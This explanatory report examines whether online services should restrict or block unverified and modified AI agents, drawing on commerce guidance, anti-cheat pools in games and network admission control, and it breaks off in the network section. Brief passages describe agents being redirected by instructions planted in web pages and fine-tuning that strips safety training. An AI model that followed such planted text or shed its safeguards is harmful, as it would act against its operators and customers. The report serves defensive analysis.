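# Quarantine or exclusion for unverified and modified AI agents

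## The choice between restricting an agent and blocking it

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to plan and take actions, often for a person or organisation. Agents now compare prices, book travel, answer support tickets and buy goods, much of it on websites and networks that belong to somebody else. The people who run those services have to decide how much to let an agent do, but they often cannot tell where it came from or whether anyone has altered it since its developer tested it. Game companies, network administrators and phone makers made similar decisions about cheaters, infected laptops and tampered handsets long before AI agents came along, and their experience is a large part of the evidence on the subject.

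Suppose a marketplace receives an order for three phones from an agent it has never dealt with. The delivery address has no purchase history, the card is unfamiliar, and the agent gives a name that anyone could have typed. The agent may be acting for a busy parent or for a fraudster with stolen card numbers, and both may be running the same free software. Mastercard's *Developer Playbook on Preparing for Agentic Commerce*, a guide for merchants, acknowledges that a shop cannot tell the two apart without identity verification.

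Companies disagree about whether to block agents. eBay's user agreement, effective 20 February 2026, forbids "buy-for-me agents" and any automated flow that tries to place orders without human review, unless eBay has given permission, according to PYMNTS's *eBay Blocks Use of AI 'Buy-For-Me' Agents*. The older clause, quoted in Value Added Resource's *eBay Explicitly Bans AI "Buy For Me" Agents*, barred robots and scrapers in general but did not name shopping agents. Mastercard, which has a business interest in purchases going through, tells merchants that indiscriminate blocking is the worst response they could choose and compares it to blocking mobile browsers in 2010.

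### Operator, software and behaviour

The marketplace wants to know who operates the agent, what it runs, and how it behaves. People often group these questions under "trust", but each requires different evidence, and a good answer to one is a poor substitute for answers to the others.

The operator builds and deploys the agent. In the scheme in *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026), the operator controls the agent's objectives, instructions and tools and holds the account with the model vendor, the company that hosts the underlying AI model. The vendor sees only the calls to its model. An outsider such as the marketplace can interact with the agent but sees neither those calls nor the account that pays for them. There may also be a separate customer, whose permission the agent needs to spend money. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the requirement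 as establishing which agent did what, on whose behalf and with what authorisation.

An identity credential is cryptographic evidence of who operates an agent or vouches for it. An unverified agent is one whose operator, origin or authority the receiving side cannot establish. This was nearly the norm at the end of 2025. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) found that only seven of 30 prominent agents published the stable names and network addresses that let a website check a claim of origin, and six presented themselves as ordinary Chrome traffic. Only one, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, signed its requests cryptographically. A missing credential was therefore weak evidence of bad intent, since most honest agents had none.

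Knowing whether an agent's operator is a credentialed company or an anonymous hobbyist does not establish what the agent runs or whether its model has been altered. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a language model plus two layers of ordinary software: a harness, which turns the model's outputs into actions and feeds the results back, and a scaffold, which gives the model access to particular tools and services. Attestation is evidence, usually signed, of what software or model a machine is running.

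Neither kind of evidence establishes how the agent will behave. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) point out in *AI Identity* that the same model can produce different outputs from the same inputs, so a credential for what an agent is "cannot guarantee what it will *do*". They add that somebody can plant instructions in text the agent reads, or steal its credentials, without changing the underlying model. For example, a well-known firm's approved shopping agent could read a doctored product page and order the wrong thing. The marketplace can learn how an agent behaves only by giving it some access and tracking how many cards fail, how fast orders come in, and how many end in disputes.

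### What "modified" covers

A modified agent is one whose model weights, instructions or tools differ from a version that somebody declared or approved. A home-made agent that nobody ever declared is unverified but not modified, because there is no reference version to compare it with.

A developer can alter the weights of an agent's model, which are the numbers it learned in training, by fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples) or by compression, which stores each weight with fewer bits so that the model fits on a smaller machine. The operator can also swap the whole model. The instructions, usually a standing text called the system prompt, take a few seconds to edit. An operator can replace or patch any of the agent's tools, the functions and outside services it can call, without changing the model. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026), a design its developers tested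 in simulation, checks for a swapped model, replaced tool code and an altered system prompt just before the agent's model runs. Any mismatch leads to refusal, whether the cause is sabotage or a corrected typo in the prompt.

Most modification is probably innocent. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analyzes downloads from Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing AI models. In its 2025 data, compressed models accounted for 12.2% of downloads and models with lightweight fine-tuning for 8.8%. Groups that mainly repackage other developers' models to run more efficiently accounted for over 22% of downloads in the most recent year. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) counts 11,598 "uncensored" language models among more than 700,000 on the same site, or about 1.7%. That is a share of models, not of downloads, and many people who want an uncensored model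 have no criminal intent. These figures don't estimate how many agents are malicious, but they suggest that a service that treats every modified model as hostile will mostly affect people who wanted the model to run on a laptop.

Ignoring modification is unsafe. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a few hundred examples and a few hundred dollars of computing are enough to remove a model's safety training, so a safety evaluation of the released model does not carry over to modified versions. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) notes that people have fine-tuned many openly downloadable models specifically to perform harmful tasks or disable safeguards.

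Even compression, which looks like the most harmless change, has uneven effects. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) compared three small chat models with their compressed copies. Mild compression did not significantly change how often the models refused harmful requests. Stronger compression made one model more likely to continue a harmful reply once it had begun, made another refuse more often, and did not significantly change the third. *Quantization Undoes Alignment* (2026), which covers even harsher compression, found that between 6% and 21% of test items that had drawn no biased answers from the original models drew biased answers after compression.

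A marketplace can learn rather little from the mere fact that an agent has been modified. It needs a fresh check of the altered version. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* takes roughly this position, holding that material changes such as fine-tuning should trigger a new attestation.

### Four responses

The marketplace can admit the agent fully and process its order like any other. It can put the agent in a restricted tier, where it stays in the shared environment but has fewer permitted actions, lower limits or closer monitoring. It can move the agent to a separate pool, where suspect participants can interact only with one another. Or it can exclude the agent by refusing it all access. "Quarantine" here covers both the restricted tier and the separate pool, which is a little wider than the everyday sense of the word.

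Mastercard recommends something close to a restricted tier for unknown agents. They may browse and search freely, since purchases begin there, but at checkout they face a spending cap, a limit on the number of requests, confirmation by email or text message, and a requirement to sign in to a customer account. Agents with payment-network credentials skip most of these restrictions, and agents with a record of bad conduct are blocked.

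Putting suspect agents in a separate pool works poorly for a shop, because a suspect buyer who can deal only with suspect sellers is unlikely to receive three phones. It makes more sense where participants mainly deal with each other, as players do in an online game.

Quarantined participants also need a way to fix the fault and regain full access, which is called remediation. For example, the customer might sign in, or the operator might restore the approved prompt. Without such steps, the restriction becomes permanent, and the marketplace keeps losing most of an honest customer's business with no further gain in safety.

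Exclusion is already common on the web. For *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, Chen, Chen and Karray (2026) requested pages from the 10,000 most popular sites, once as an ordinary browser and once under the name of ChatGPT's page fetcher, with everything else held the same. On 21% of sites, the browser got the page but the self-declared agent was refused. A made-up research bot was refused on only 5.7%. When the researchers sent requests through a vendor's genuine fetcher, from an address the vendor publishes, it received 77% of the pages that sites had refused to the researchers' unverified copy. Many of these sites therefore seem willing to serve the agent if they can verify its identity. Each harmless agent they turn away is a false positive, as is any harmless agent, user or device that a service restricts or blocks.

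### A simple model of the decision

Reid and colleagues define risk in the standard way, as the likelihood of a harm multiplied by its severity. The marketplace has to weigh that risk against the business it would lose by being careful, and a small expected-value model shows this tradeoff.

Suppose the marketplace cannot tell the agents in a group apart. A share *p* of them are malicious, meaning that they would do harm if admitted, whether because of a dishonest operator, a fault or a hijacked prompt. Admitting a harmless agent is worth *v*, and a malicious agent with full access does harm *h*. Quarantine keeps a share *b* of the harmless agents' value and costs *c* per agent to run. Its leakage, *l*, is the share of potential harm that still gets out.

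The worked example uses 1,000 agents with *p* = 3%, *v* = 1, *h* = 50, *b* = 40%, *l* = 5% and *c* = 0. These numbers are illustrative and do not come from a real marketplace.

| Response | Result per agent | Result for 1,000 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Full admission | (1 − p)v − ph | 970 − 1,500 = −530 |
| Quarantine | (1 − p)bv − plh − c | 388 − 75 = +313 |
| Exclusion | 0 | 0 |

Thirty malicious agents do more damage than 970 harmless ones are worth, so admitting every agent loses money. Exclusion avoids the loss but forgoes all 970 units of honest business. Quarantine gives up more than half of that business but stops nearly all of the harm, so it yields more than either alternative.

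Quarantine's lead depends on low leakage. Each extra percentage point of leakage reduces the lead by 15 units, and above about 26% quarantine does worse than turning every agent away. Running costs also reduce the lead, and at 0.31 per agent, roughly a third of the value of a harmless order, they eliminate almost all of it.

The best response also depends on the share of malicious agents and the size of the harm they do. With the other numbers fixed, full admission is best when fewer than about 1.2% of agents are malicious, quarantine is best between about 1.2% and 14%, and exclusion is best above that. At *p* = 3%, quarantine is best when a malicious agent does between about 20 and 259 times as much damage as a harmless one brings in value. Below that range, full admission is better because the restrictions are not worth the lost sales. Above it, exclusion is better because even 5% leakage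 does too much damage.

With no running cost, quarantine beats exclusion when p/(1 − p) is less than bv/(lh), and it beats full admission when p/(1 − p) is greater than (1 − b)v/((1 − l)h). Both conditions can hold only if *b*, the share of value kept, is larger than *l*, the share of harm let through. A restriction that keeps 40% of the value and lets through 40% of the harm reduces both equally, so it is not the best choice at any level of suspicion. Slowing every agent down equally may well come close to this. A good restriction has to limit what attackers want to do more than what customers want to do, as free browsing with a cap on spending does.

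The model can also estimate the value of a credential check. Suppose a check splits the same 1,000 agents into 600 with a credential, of which 3 are malicious, and 400 without, of which 27 are. The marketplace gains 447 units by fully admitting the first group and about 82 by quarantining the second. The total is about 529 units, compared with 313 for quarantining everyone, so the check is worth up to 216 units even though it gives three malicious agents full access.

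The value *v* is easy to get wrong because it is only what the marketplace gains over what would have happened anyway. If a customer whose agent is blocked opens the site and orders by hand, exclusion costs the marketplace very little, but if the customer goes to a competitor, the marketplace loses the whole sale. The calculation leaves out the customer's wasted time, and a regulator might want to count it.

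### What the model leaves out

The score of zero for exclusion assumes that blocked agents stay away. Many will not, because their operators can easily discard one identity and return under another. Chen and colleagues found that most of the refusals they measured disappeared once the agent claimed to be a browser. If six of the thirty malicious agents came back this way and got full access, exclusion would score −300 instead of zero. Quarantine has the same weakness, though perhaps to a lesser degree, because an attacker who still has some access has less reason to start again under a new identity.

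The model also treats *p* as fixed, although the response affects who turns up. Strict treatment may put attackers off, and a quarantine with a known gap may draw them in. The strength of deterrence depends on whether a penalty reaches a person. Reid and colleagues observe that agent identities are transient and that deterrents such as dismissal or liability do not apply to agents. Blocking is therefore likely to deter a verified company, which would lose future business, more than the operator of an anonymous agent, who may lose only a few minutes.

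Quarantine also lets the marketplace learn from how agents behave. A service that blocks every unknown agent never finds out whether its estimate of *p* was right, because it never sees what those agents would have done. Mastercard advises merchants to track which agents visit, how often they buy and where in the checkout they fail. The marketplace could use that information to set better limits for later agents, and the benefit might justify a quarantine that loses a little money at first. I would not rely too heavily on this where attackers are patient, however, because Reid and colleagues warn that evidence from behaviour builds up only over repeated interactions and that an adversary can easily manipulate it.

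Finally, *l* includes only the harm that gets out of quarantine. In a separate pool, the 970 harmless agents share space with the 30 malicious ones, and the calculation counts any harm the malicious agents do to them as zero, including harm that spreads from one agent to the next. If each malicious agent did a little over 10 units of damage to others in the pool, about a fifth of what it could do outside, quarantine would be no better than exclusion, and the harm would fall on customers the marketplace had put there by mistake.

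## Online games that separate cheaters and unproven accounts

Game companies have used separate player pools since at least 1997, first for players they had caught misbehaving and later for accounts they doubted. Most cheats are programs, such as aimbots, which aim the player's gun automatically, and wallhacks, which show opponents through walls. A player who runs one resembles a modified agent, while a new account with no history is closer to an unverified agent.

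### Pools for proven cheaters

On 21 March 2014, Respawn Entertainment began matching detected cheaters in its new shooter, Titanfall, only with one another. FairFight, a commercial detection system, flagged them. PC Gamer's *Titanfall now forces cheaters to play with other cheaters* describes the rules. Flagged players saw a red message in the lobby, the screen where players wait for a match. If one member of a party (a group of friends who queue together) was flagged, the whole party played in the cheaters' pool. The friends were not flagged themselves and could return to ordinary matches as soon as the flagged player left. Anyone who thought Respawn had made a mistake could report it by email.

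Without the party rule, a flagged player could have got back into ordinary matches by joining a clean friend's party. Respawn knew the rule also put pressure on friendships. Its network engineer, Jon Shiring, and its community manager, Abbie Heppe, told Nutt (2014) in an interview about *Titanfall* that they expected people to stop wanting to play with a friend who cheats, and that they were "okay with" that.

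The idea predates Respawn's use of it. Kotaku Australia traces it to Chron X, a 1997 turn-based strategy game that sent disruptive players to an in-game Antarctica, where they could play only with each other. GameSpot's *Max Payne 3 cheaters getting quarantined* reported that Rockstar Games announced a "Cheaters Pool" for Max Payne 3 in June 2012, and Ubergizmo (2012) reported that it went live the next month. The pool was for players who used hacked save files, modified copies of the game or other exploits. Rockstar kept the option of forgiving them, but warned in a statement quoted by GameWatcher (2012) that a second offence would bring "indefinite banishment".

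The best-known argument for pooling cheaters instead of banning them is that pooled cheaters have less reason to start again because their accounts still work. According to ESL's *Titanfall*, a commentary on an esports company's website, a banned cheater has to buy a new copy and may go on cheating with it. Respawn did not make this argument. Shiring and Heppe told Nutt that repeatedly buying new copies would get annoying and expensive for a cheater whether the studio had pooled or banned the old account. The ESL commentary concedes that a pooled player who is tired of the pool can buy the game again.

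Whether pooling cheaters works better than banning them depends on the price of a new copy and on how tolerable the pool is. Suppose a cheater expects to get $80 worth of enjoyment from a new account before being caught again, and a copy costs $60. After a ban, the cheater buys another copy because doing so still leaves a gain of $20. If play in the pool is worth $30, the cheater does better by staying there. If it is worth only $10, the cheater buys a new copy, just as after a ban. A pool therefore holds back only cheaters who would gain from buying again, but would gain less than they do by staying in the pool.

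Punishing cheaters therefore conflicts with containing them. Respawn advertised its cheater pool as "the Wimbledon of aimbot contests" and warned that it could be frustrating. A more frustrating pool gave cheaters more reason to leave it for a new account.

The difficulty is worse where accounts are free, as in Respawn's later game Apex Legends. The Next Web's *Apex Legends is punishing cheaters by making them fight each other* (2019) reported that the studio said in July 2019 it was working on a system to match detected cheaters and spammers with each other. In the example above, a free game reduces the $60 price to zero, so the pool would have to be worth more than $80 to keep the cheater in, and hardly any pool could be. The article suggested not telling cheaters that they are in the pool. That might work for a while, though a player who keeps meeting aimbots will probably guess. Secrecy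 also leaves wrongly accused players with nothing to appeal against, a concern the article raises.

Apex Legends was also stricter about players who team up with cheaters. Its developer, Respawn, declared that "partying up with cheaters is still cheating", even for a player who used no cheat. This policy addresses players who let a cheater carry them up the rankings, but Kotaku Australia cites a player's objection that people often unknowingly join a party with a cheater.

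Futter (2014) points out in *Respawn Details Titanfall Anti-Cheat Measures* that no pooled player can accuse Respawn of destroying a $60 purchase. But access to the pool may not be worth much to honest players flagged by mistake, because they mostly get shot by cheaters who still have aimbots. In the terms of the marketplace example, the share of value that quarantine preserves for them could be close to zero. A pool is therefore defensible only if detection is very accurate. Respawn told Nutt that it had seen no false reports from FairFight, but the system had been enforcing penalties for only two weeks.

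None of these companies appears to have published results, such as how many pooled cheaters bought a new copy, stopped cheating or won an appeal. Nutt's interview covers Respawn's expectations, not results. The case for pooling proven cheaters rests on plausible reasoning and a few studios' willingness to try it.

### From a phone number to a hidden score

Most of the accounts that a game company worries about have no proven offence and too little history to judge. Valve, which makes the shooter Counter-Strike and runs the PC game store Steam, has tried two ways of handling such accounts.

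The first was Prime matchmaking, which Valve introduced in 2016 in Counter-Strike: Global Offensive (CS:GO), the version of the game at the time. It began as an experiment to find out whether players had better matches when everyone had linked a phone number, according to text from the game's files in PC Gamer's *Valve considers 'Prime' matchmaking for CS:GO*. Each number could be linked to only one account, and a phone number is harder to replace than an email address. Valve later also required players to reach rank 21 through ordinary play.

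In November 2017, Valve wrote in *Trust Factor Matchmaking* that Prime had "created a hard boundary in the CS:GO community" and separated people who would have been happy to play together. An honest player at rank 20 was excluded from Prime along with every throwaway cheating account.

Valve's replacement, Trust Factor, is a score with no single cut-off. It draws on a player's time in Counter-Strike, time in other Steam games, how often other players have reported them for cheating, and other factors that Valve does not disclose. Phone numbers and rank still count, but a player who lacks one of them can make up for it with years of ordinary behaviour. The system tries to match players with similar scores, so a player with a slightly lower score should get slightly less trusted opponents and teammates instead of being moved to another pool. The separation is also looser. *CS2 - Trust Factor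 Matchmaking*, Valve's support page for the current version of the game, says that the range of players in a match varies with the time of day, the region and the map. Trusted and untrusted players are more likely to meet when few people are online.

Valve's evidence that the score works is thin. In its 2017 post, Valve wrote that most players generated fewer reports in matches made with Trust Factor, whether or not they had Prime status. But reports are a poor measure of cheating. Activision found that more than 60% of the cheating reports in its shooter Call of Duty: Warzone were against console players, although consoles account for a very small part of the cheating it detects. Valve's comparison is also partly circular, because the score is based partly on how often players are reported. If Valve puts heavily reported players together, everyone else's matches will generate fewer reports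 even if some of the reported players are innocent.

A better-known figure comes from Valve developer John McDonald, who wrote in a Twitter reply to a player on 6 December 2020 that "most high trust players (which is about 96% of players)" met cheaters in about 1 in 40 matches. WIN.gg's *CSGO dev says trusted accounts see few cheaters, players disagree* quotes his message in full but miscalculates the rate as 6% of matches instead of 2.5%. It also describes the cheaters as "confirmed", a word McDonald did not use. A competitive match has ten players, so each player meets nine others. If cheaters usually appear one at a time, the figure implies about one cheater for every 360 players met.

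This rate is low, but it does not show what Trust Factor achieved, because McDonald gave no rate from before the system or from matches without it. He also did not explain how Valve counted cheaters, so the figure may leave out those it never detected. An average can also hide large differences between players. The player he was answering claimed good trust and thought he met cheaters in almost a fifth of his games. He may have been wrong, but Activision's head of game security has acknowledged such differences in Call of Duty. GamerHeadlines' *Call Of Duty Anti-Cheat Boss Explains Ban Reviews* (2026) summarizes an interview in which he reported a very low overall rate of affected matches but said that professionals and streamers at the top of the rankings meet more cheaters than the average player does.

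McDonald's message doesn't cover the other 4% of players, whose figure would be the most useful. If low-trust matches are full of cheaters, the system gives everyone else clean games at the expense of honest people with little history. If those matches are only a little worse than others, the system is a mild restriction that harms few people.

Honest players in that group have little chance of finding out where they stand, because Valve does not show players their scores. It also keeps the list of factors private, saying that players should not have to worry about particular actions and that any list would soon be out of date. Another reason, common across the industry, is that the details would help people who write cheats. The only direct hint is a warning Valve gives when players with Prime status queue together and one member's trust is low enough to affect the match. As in Titanfall,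 one person's standing determines the whole party's, because the lowest score counts.

Players who suspect they have a low score can email Valve. Valve invites these messages so that it can investigate and improve the system, but it does not promise a decision or a correction. This falls well short of an appeal. Players with an unexplained low score also don't know what to dispute, as they would if they were accused of using an aimbot. Valve's only advice is to keep playing legitimately, which for a low-trust player means more hours in bad matches. Players surrounded by cheaters probably report one another more, and because reports affect the score, this may keep their scores low. Valve has not published enough to show whether it corrects for this.

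In April 2021, after a period of complaints about cheaters, Valve announced that recent bad matches might have happened because "Trust wasn't working right", GINX TV reported. Players couldn't see their trust scores, so they had no way to distinguish a fault in Valve's system from a drop in their own score. If the scores had been visible, thousands of players could have spotted the problem and reported it.

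Secrecy also does not stop a cheater who opens a new account. Counter-Strike has been free to play since 2018, and a banned cheater can be back within minutes, according to *How Bad Is the CS2 Cheating Problem?* on the community site csdb.gg. A graded score handles this better than a ban alone because a new account has little history. Valve says that new players do not necessarily start with low scores, but that those who start high have a good record elsewhere on Steam. A cheater who has just replaced a banned account has no such record. Neither does a teenager who has just bought a first computer, and for a while the system cannot tell them apart.

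### Accounts under review

Call of Duty holds suspicious accounts in a separate pool while Activision decides what to do with them. Activision calls this limited matchmaking, and players call it a shadowban. TechPowerUp reported that an early version matched suspected cheaters with each other in Modern Warfare and Warzone. Activision's 2025 progress report, *RICOCHET Anti-Cheat Update*, describes a system that works in much the same way. A sudden change in behaviour, or improbably good results from a brand-new account, can trigger an alarm that moves the account into the pool at once. Its owner can keep playing there while staff gather evidence. Activision stresses that an account in the pool is not a confirmed cheater.

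Separating suspected cheaters lets a game company act quickly. Banning them on weak evidence would hit many innocent people, and waiting for strong evidence would let cheaters spoil matches in the meantime. In early 2025 Activision said that less than 0.15% of players were in limited matchmaking and that it had sped up its reviews.

The number of people affected is larger than that, because Activision also puts a suspected player's party in the pool. In September of that year, Activision's *RICOCHET Anti-Cheat™ Update* (2025) disclosed that more than 75% of the people in the pool were there only because of their party. That is at least three companions for every suspected account, so if 0.1% of players were under review, the pool would hold at least 0.4% of players. Some of those companions may cheat too, and they can all get out by leaving the party. Until that month, however, the game did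 not tell them they were in the pool. Activision then started notifying both the suspected player and the rest of the party.

The marketplace example counted harm inside the pool as zero, and limited matchmaking shows how far off that was. If the party figures are typical, at least half of the players a cheater can shoot at in the pool are not suspected of cheating. The party rule is hard to drop because without it, any suspect could leave the pool by playing with a friend. A service that restricts one of an operator's agents would face the same problem if the agent could pass its work to an unrestricted partner.

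A separate pool also needs enough players to fill its matches. Since June 2026, Activision has put players whose PCs fail a hardware check into a separate pool, but there are so few of them that they can play only one mode in each of two games, according to its *RICOCHET Anti-Cheat™ Update* (2026) for that season. Better detection shrinks the pool, so the honest players who remain get fewer matches, with a higher share of cheaters in them.

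Players in limited matchmaking have weak rights. Under Activision's *Call of Duty Security and Enforcement Policy*, they and their party may earn no progression, the points that unlock weapons and equipment. Activision can return an account to normal play and put it back in the pool at any time. On its appeals page, Activision rules out appeals against limited matchmaking and warns that leaving the pool does not mean the company has cleared the account. Activision does not state a maximum length for the restriction, so a player has only the company's word that the review will end. This weakens any argument that a short restriction needs no appeal because the review is supposed to do the same job.

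Bans come with more formal but limited rights. Players may appeal a permanent ban, but Activision will overturn it only if somebody had hacked the account. The rule doesn't cover errors by the detection system, which do happen. Parreno (2026) reports in *Call of Duty RICOCHET Team Just Admitted They Placed An Erroneous Player Ban* that Activision banned the professional player FormaL during a test release because two separate detections had overlapped in an unusual way. The company quickly reversed the ban and fixed the fault. In 2024 it had restored the account of a well-known streamer, BobbyPoff, after weeks of abuse against him as a supposed cheater, according to Insider Gaming. Both men had large audiences, and Parreno asks whether a player without one would have been treated the same way. Activision has published no false positive rate that would answer the question.

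Activision mostly excludes confirmed cheaters. By the spring of 2025 it had issued more than 228,000 bans since the release of Black Ops 6 the previous autumn. It said it had removed 23% of cheaters before their first match, so about three-quarters of those it caught had already played at least one. In an interview summarized by GamerHeadlines, Activision's security chief said that every ban gives cheat makers some feedback about how the company detected their software. A hidden restriction can avoid this. Activision has sometimes delayed bans for this reason, among others. In August 2025 it disrupted more than 55,000 cheaters during matches, by making their weapons disappear or their cars explode, and collected information that an immediate ban would have hidden before banning them permanently. Until then, these players were in something like a restricted tier.

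One of the few published outcome figures in this field comes from Activision's temporary bans on players who use devices that sit between the controller and the console and correct their aim. Nearly two-thirds of those banned came back to Black Ops 7 without the devices, according to the company's June 2026 update. The figure is self-reported, has no comparison group, and may miss players who switched to a device that Activision cannot detect. Ordinary shops sell these devices, so some buyers probably thought the game allowed them, and a short ban with a stated reason may have corrected the mistake. Such a ban is unlikely to work as well on someone who pays a monthly fee for an aimbot and knows it is cheating.

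Activision also has a problem with free accounts, since Warzone costs nothing. Its *RICOCHET Anti-Cheat™ Update* (2026) describes a rule introduced that April, which requires new PC accounts to enter a code sent by text message unless the owner has bought a recent Call of Duty game. Valve had used phone numbers to sort players into pools, whereas Activision makes them a condition of entry for these accounts. Activision bans devices as well as accounts, which makes it more expensive to come back, but the ban can stay on a machine after its owner sells it. The company advises people to be careful when buying second-hand hardware and doesn't accept appeals against device bans.

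### Paying to join a cleaner pool

Rust is a survival game made by Facepunch Studios. Since March 2025, owners of Rust servers have been able to make them "premium", which means that only players who own at least $15 worth of in-game items may join. Most of these items are skins, decorative designs that people buy and trade for real money. Rust players do not need a phone number or a long record. Facepunch's *Premium Servers* (2025) describes the scheme as an experiment and an extra obstacle to disposable cheating accounts. Facepunch does not expect it to stop every cheater.

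Facepunch chose the threshold by comparing banned accounts with regular ones. According to Rustafied, a Rust community site, cheaters typically had less than $20 in items, long-term players often had more, and the value of an inventory is difficult to fake. The company first announced a $20 minimum, then lowered it to $15 to let more people in.

The test has a high false positive rate. Rustadia, a community server that caters partly to beginners, checked its own players and found that 64.62% of them would not qualify. It decided to stay open to everybody because it had no evidence that cheating was a major problem there. Its players' skins are probably worth less than average, but on a server like this one, about 65% of honest players would fall below $15. Even if every cheater did too, failing the test would raise the odds that an account is a cheater's by a factor of only 1/0.65, or about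 1.5. An account with a 1% chance of being a cheater's would go to about 1.5%, which is too low to justify treating its owner as a suspect.

Passing the test can be much more informative. Suppose that 10% of cheaters own enough items, compared with 35% of honest players. Passing then lowers the chance that an account belongs to a cheater from 1% to about 0.3%. It is therefore reasonable to use the minimum to select players for a pool with fewer cheaters, but not to exclude players from the ordinary pool. Facepunch has used it only for selection. Server owners choose whether to join the scheme, and players who don't qualify can still use the remaining servers. The same reasoning applies to identity credentials for agents while most honest agents lack them.

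A determined cheater can buy $15 worth of skins, so the requirement works as an entry fee, provided that the skins can't be moved off the account after a ban. A cheater caught once a week would pay about $65 a month, which would deter casual cheaters more than people who already pay for their cheats. Facepunch promised to monitor the effect closely, but its launch post has no results. Its help page, also called *Premium Servers*, still lists the $15 minimum, so the company seems to have kept the scheme.

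### Whether cheating spreads between players

All these systems are based on the assumption that cheaters harm their opponents. If cheaters also turn some opponents into cheaters, it matters a great deal who shares a pool with them. Two studies of large game datasets are relevant to this, although neither covered a pool.

*Cheating in online gaming spreads through observation and victimization* (Kim and Tsvetkova, 2020) analyzed 1,146,941 matches of PlayerUnknown's Battlegrounds (PUBG), involving nearly two million players on a South Korean server in March 2019. PUBG is a shooter in which up to 100 players fight until one player or team is left. The game's company banned 6,161 of the players, about 0.3%, for cheating. About 60% of players were in at least one match with a cheater that month, and 15% were killed by one.

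The researchers looked for players who started to cheat within seven days of seeing a cheater kill others, being killed by one, or both. Such sequences can arise by chance, particularly among people who play a lot. To allow for this, they kept the pattern of kills in every match and randomly swapped the players who filled each position. They swapped cheaters only with cheaters and kept everyone in their own team, so that friends who cheat together would not distort the result. They did this 1,000 times and compared the real data with the shuffled versions.

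Seeing cheaters, even repeatedly, had no detectable effect on its own, and neither did being killed by them. Only players who had experienced both took up cheating more often than chance would predict. When the researchers separated single from repeated exposure, the result held consistently only for players who had both seen cheaters and been killed by them at least twice. Under a stricter definition that counted only the most conspicuous incidents, the result was also statistically significant at the usual threshold for players who had experienced one of each.

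The method shows that an effect probably exists but does not measure its size. It also depends on estimated dates, because the company published when it banned each player but not when the cheating began. For about 70% of cheaters, the researchers estimated that cheating began two days before the ban. Anyone who cheated without getting caught counts as honest.

For ordinary players, this is no reason to prefer pools to bans, since both remove the cheater from their matches. In a pool of proven cheaters, few people are left who could start cheating, apart from players the company flagged by mistake and friends who came along. But a low-trust pool, or one for accounts under review, may contain many honest players and give them the repeated double exposure that mattered in PUBG. At McDonald's rate of 1 match in 40, somebody who plays 20 matches a week meets a cheater about once every two weeks.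 If half the matches in a low-trust pool had a cheater, the same person would meet ten a week. Some suspects could then become cheaters because of the pool, and the company might take this as proof that its suspicions were right. The proposed mechanism is imitation combined with anger, so applying the result to software agents would require separate evidence.

In the second study, *Cheaters in the Steam Community Gaming Social Network* (2011), Blackburn, Simha and colleagues collected data on about 12.5 million Steam accounts in the spring of 2011. Some 720,000 of these had a public mark for cheating. In October they checked the unmarked accounts again and found that 43,465 had since been marked. Players with more cheaters among their friends were more likely to be among the newly marked. This is weaker evidence of contagion than the PUBG result, because people inclined to cheat may choose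 each other as friends. Kim and Tsvetkova make the same criticism of earlier work on friendship networks.

The Steam data are more useful for studying the effects of a ban. Valve's penalty at the time was a permanent, public mark on the player's account, along with partial exclusion. Marked players could not use protected servers for the game in which they had cheated, but they kept their accounts and could play their other games. Almost every server was protected. On one day in October 2011, only 34 of the 4,234 servers for the game Team Fortress 2 were not, and a league with its own anti-cheat system ran 26 of those. Marked players lost more friends than other players did and were more likely to make their profiles private.

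Blackburn and colleagues also point out that a marked player might put up with this rather than start afresh because Steam does not let people transfer games between accounts, so abandoning an account means losing everything bought on it. A free game gives its players no such reason to stay. Rust's inventory minimum and Activision's phone check are both meant to make an account harder to replace. A ban or a separate pool is likely to work better the more a player would lose by abandoning the account.

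The two studies suggest that the party rule could have opposing effects. Marked players lost friends, which suggests that Respawn was right to expect social pressure and that making a cheater's friends share the penalty would increase it. But friends of cheaters were also the most likely to receive a mark later, and the rule sends them into matches where they will see and suffer from more cheating. Nobody has measured which effect is larger. Activision's notices to party members at least make social pressure more likely, because friends can only leave a suspect's party if they know they are in one.

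## Admission control in company networks, for computers and now for agents

Game companies give restricted players few ways to clear themselves. By contrast, when companies began quarantining computers on their internal networks in the 2000s, the main purpose was to fix faulty machines and let them back in. Software vendors now offer quarantine for AI agents too, though in several products the word means something else.

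### Worms on unpatched laptops

Companies at the time concentrated their defences where the internal network met the internet. An employee's laptop could pick up a worm, a program that copies itself from computer to computer, at home or in a hotel and carry it past those defences. Back in the office, the worm could spread to other machines that lacked the same security patch.

Few of these laptops' owners meant any harm. *NAC Solution and Technology Overview*, from Cisco Press, which publishes guides to the network equipment maker Cisco's products, lists people who put off an update for lack of time, contractors and guests whose computers the company does not control, and firms with no means of checking their own machines. It adds that most patches require a restart at an inconvenient moment. An employee clicks "Not Now", means to install the patch that evening, and may not get round to it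 for weeks or months.

In the summer of 2004, Cisco launched Network Admission Control, a system for checking computers before they join a network. The first version ran on routers, which connect one network to another, so it could not stop an infected laptop from reaching machines on its own side of the router. A year later Cisco extended the check to the switches and wireless access points that computers connect to directly. Microsoft followed with Network Access Protection (NAP) in Windows Server 2008.

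### One laptop at the switch

One common arrangement relies on the IEEE 802.1X standard and virtual LANs (VLANs). Under 802.1X, a switch forwards no ordinary traffic from a socket until the device plugged into it has authenticated. VLANs are separate networks that run over the same switches and cables. A switch can move a device between VLANs without anyone touching a cable, and devices on different VLANs cannot reach each other unless administrators connect them.

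Suppose an employee comes back from holiday with a laptop that has missed two weeks of antivirus updates. Microsoft's *802.1X Enforcement Example* describes what happens when the employee plugs it in. The laptop sends the switch its login credentials and a report on its own condition. According to Microsoft's *Network Access Protection*, an overview for administrators, the standard report covers whether the firewall and automatic updating are on and whether the antivirus and antispyware programs are running and current. It can also cover missing security patches. The switch forwards the credentials and report to a policy server, which compares the report with the administrators' rules.

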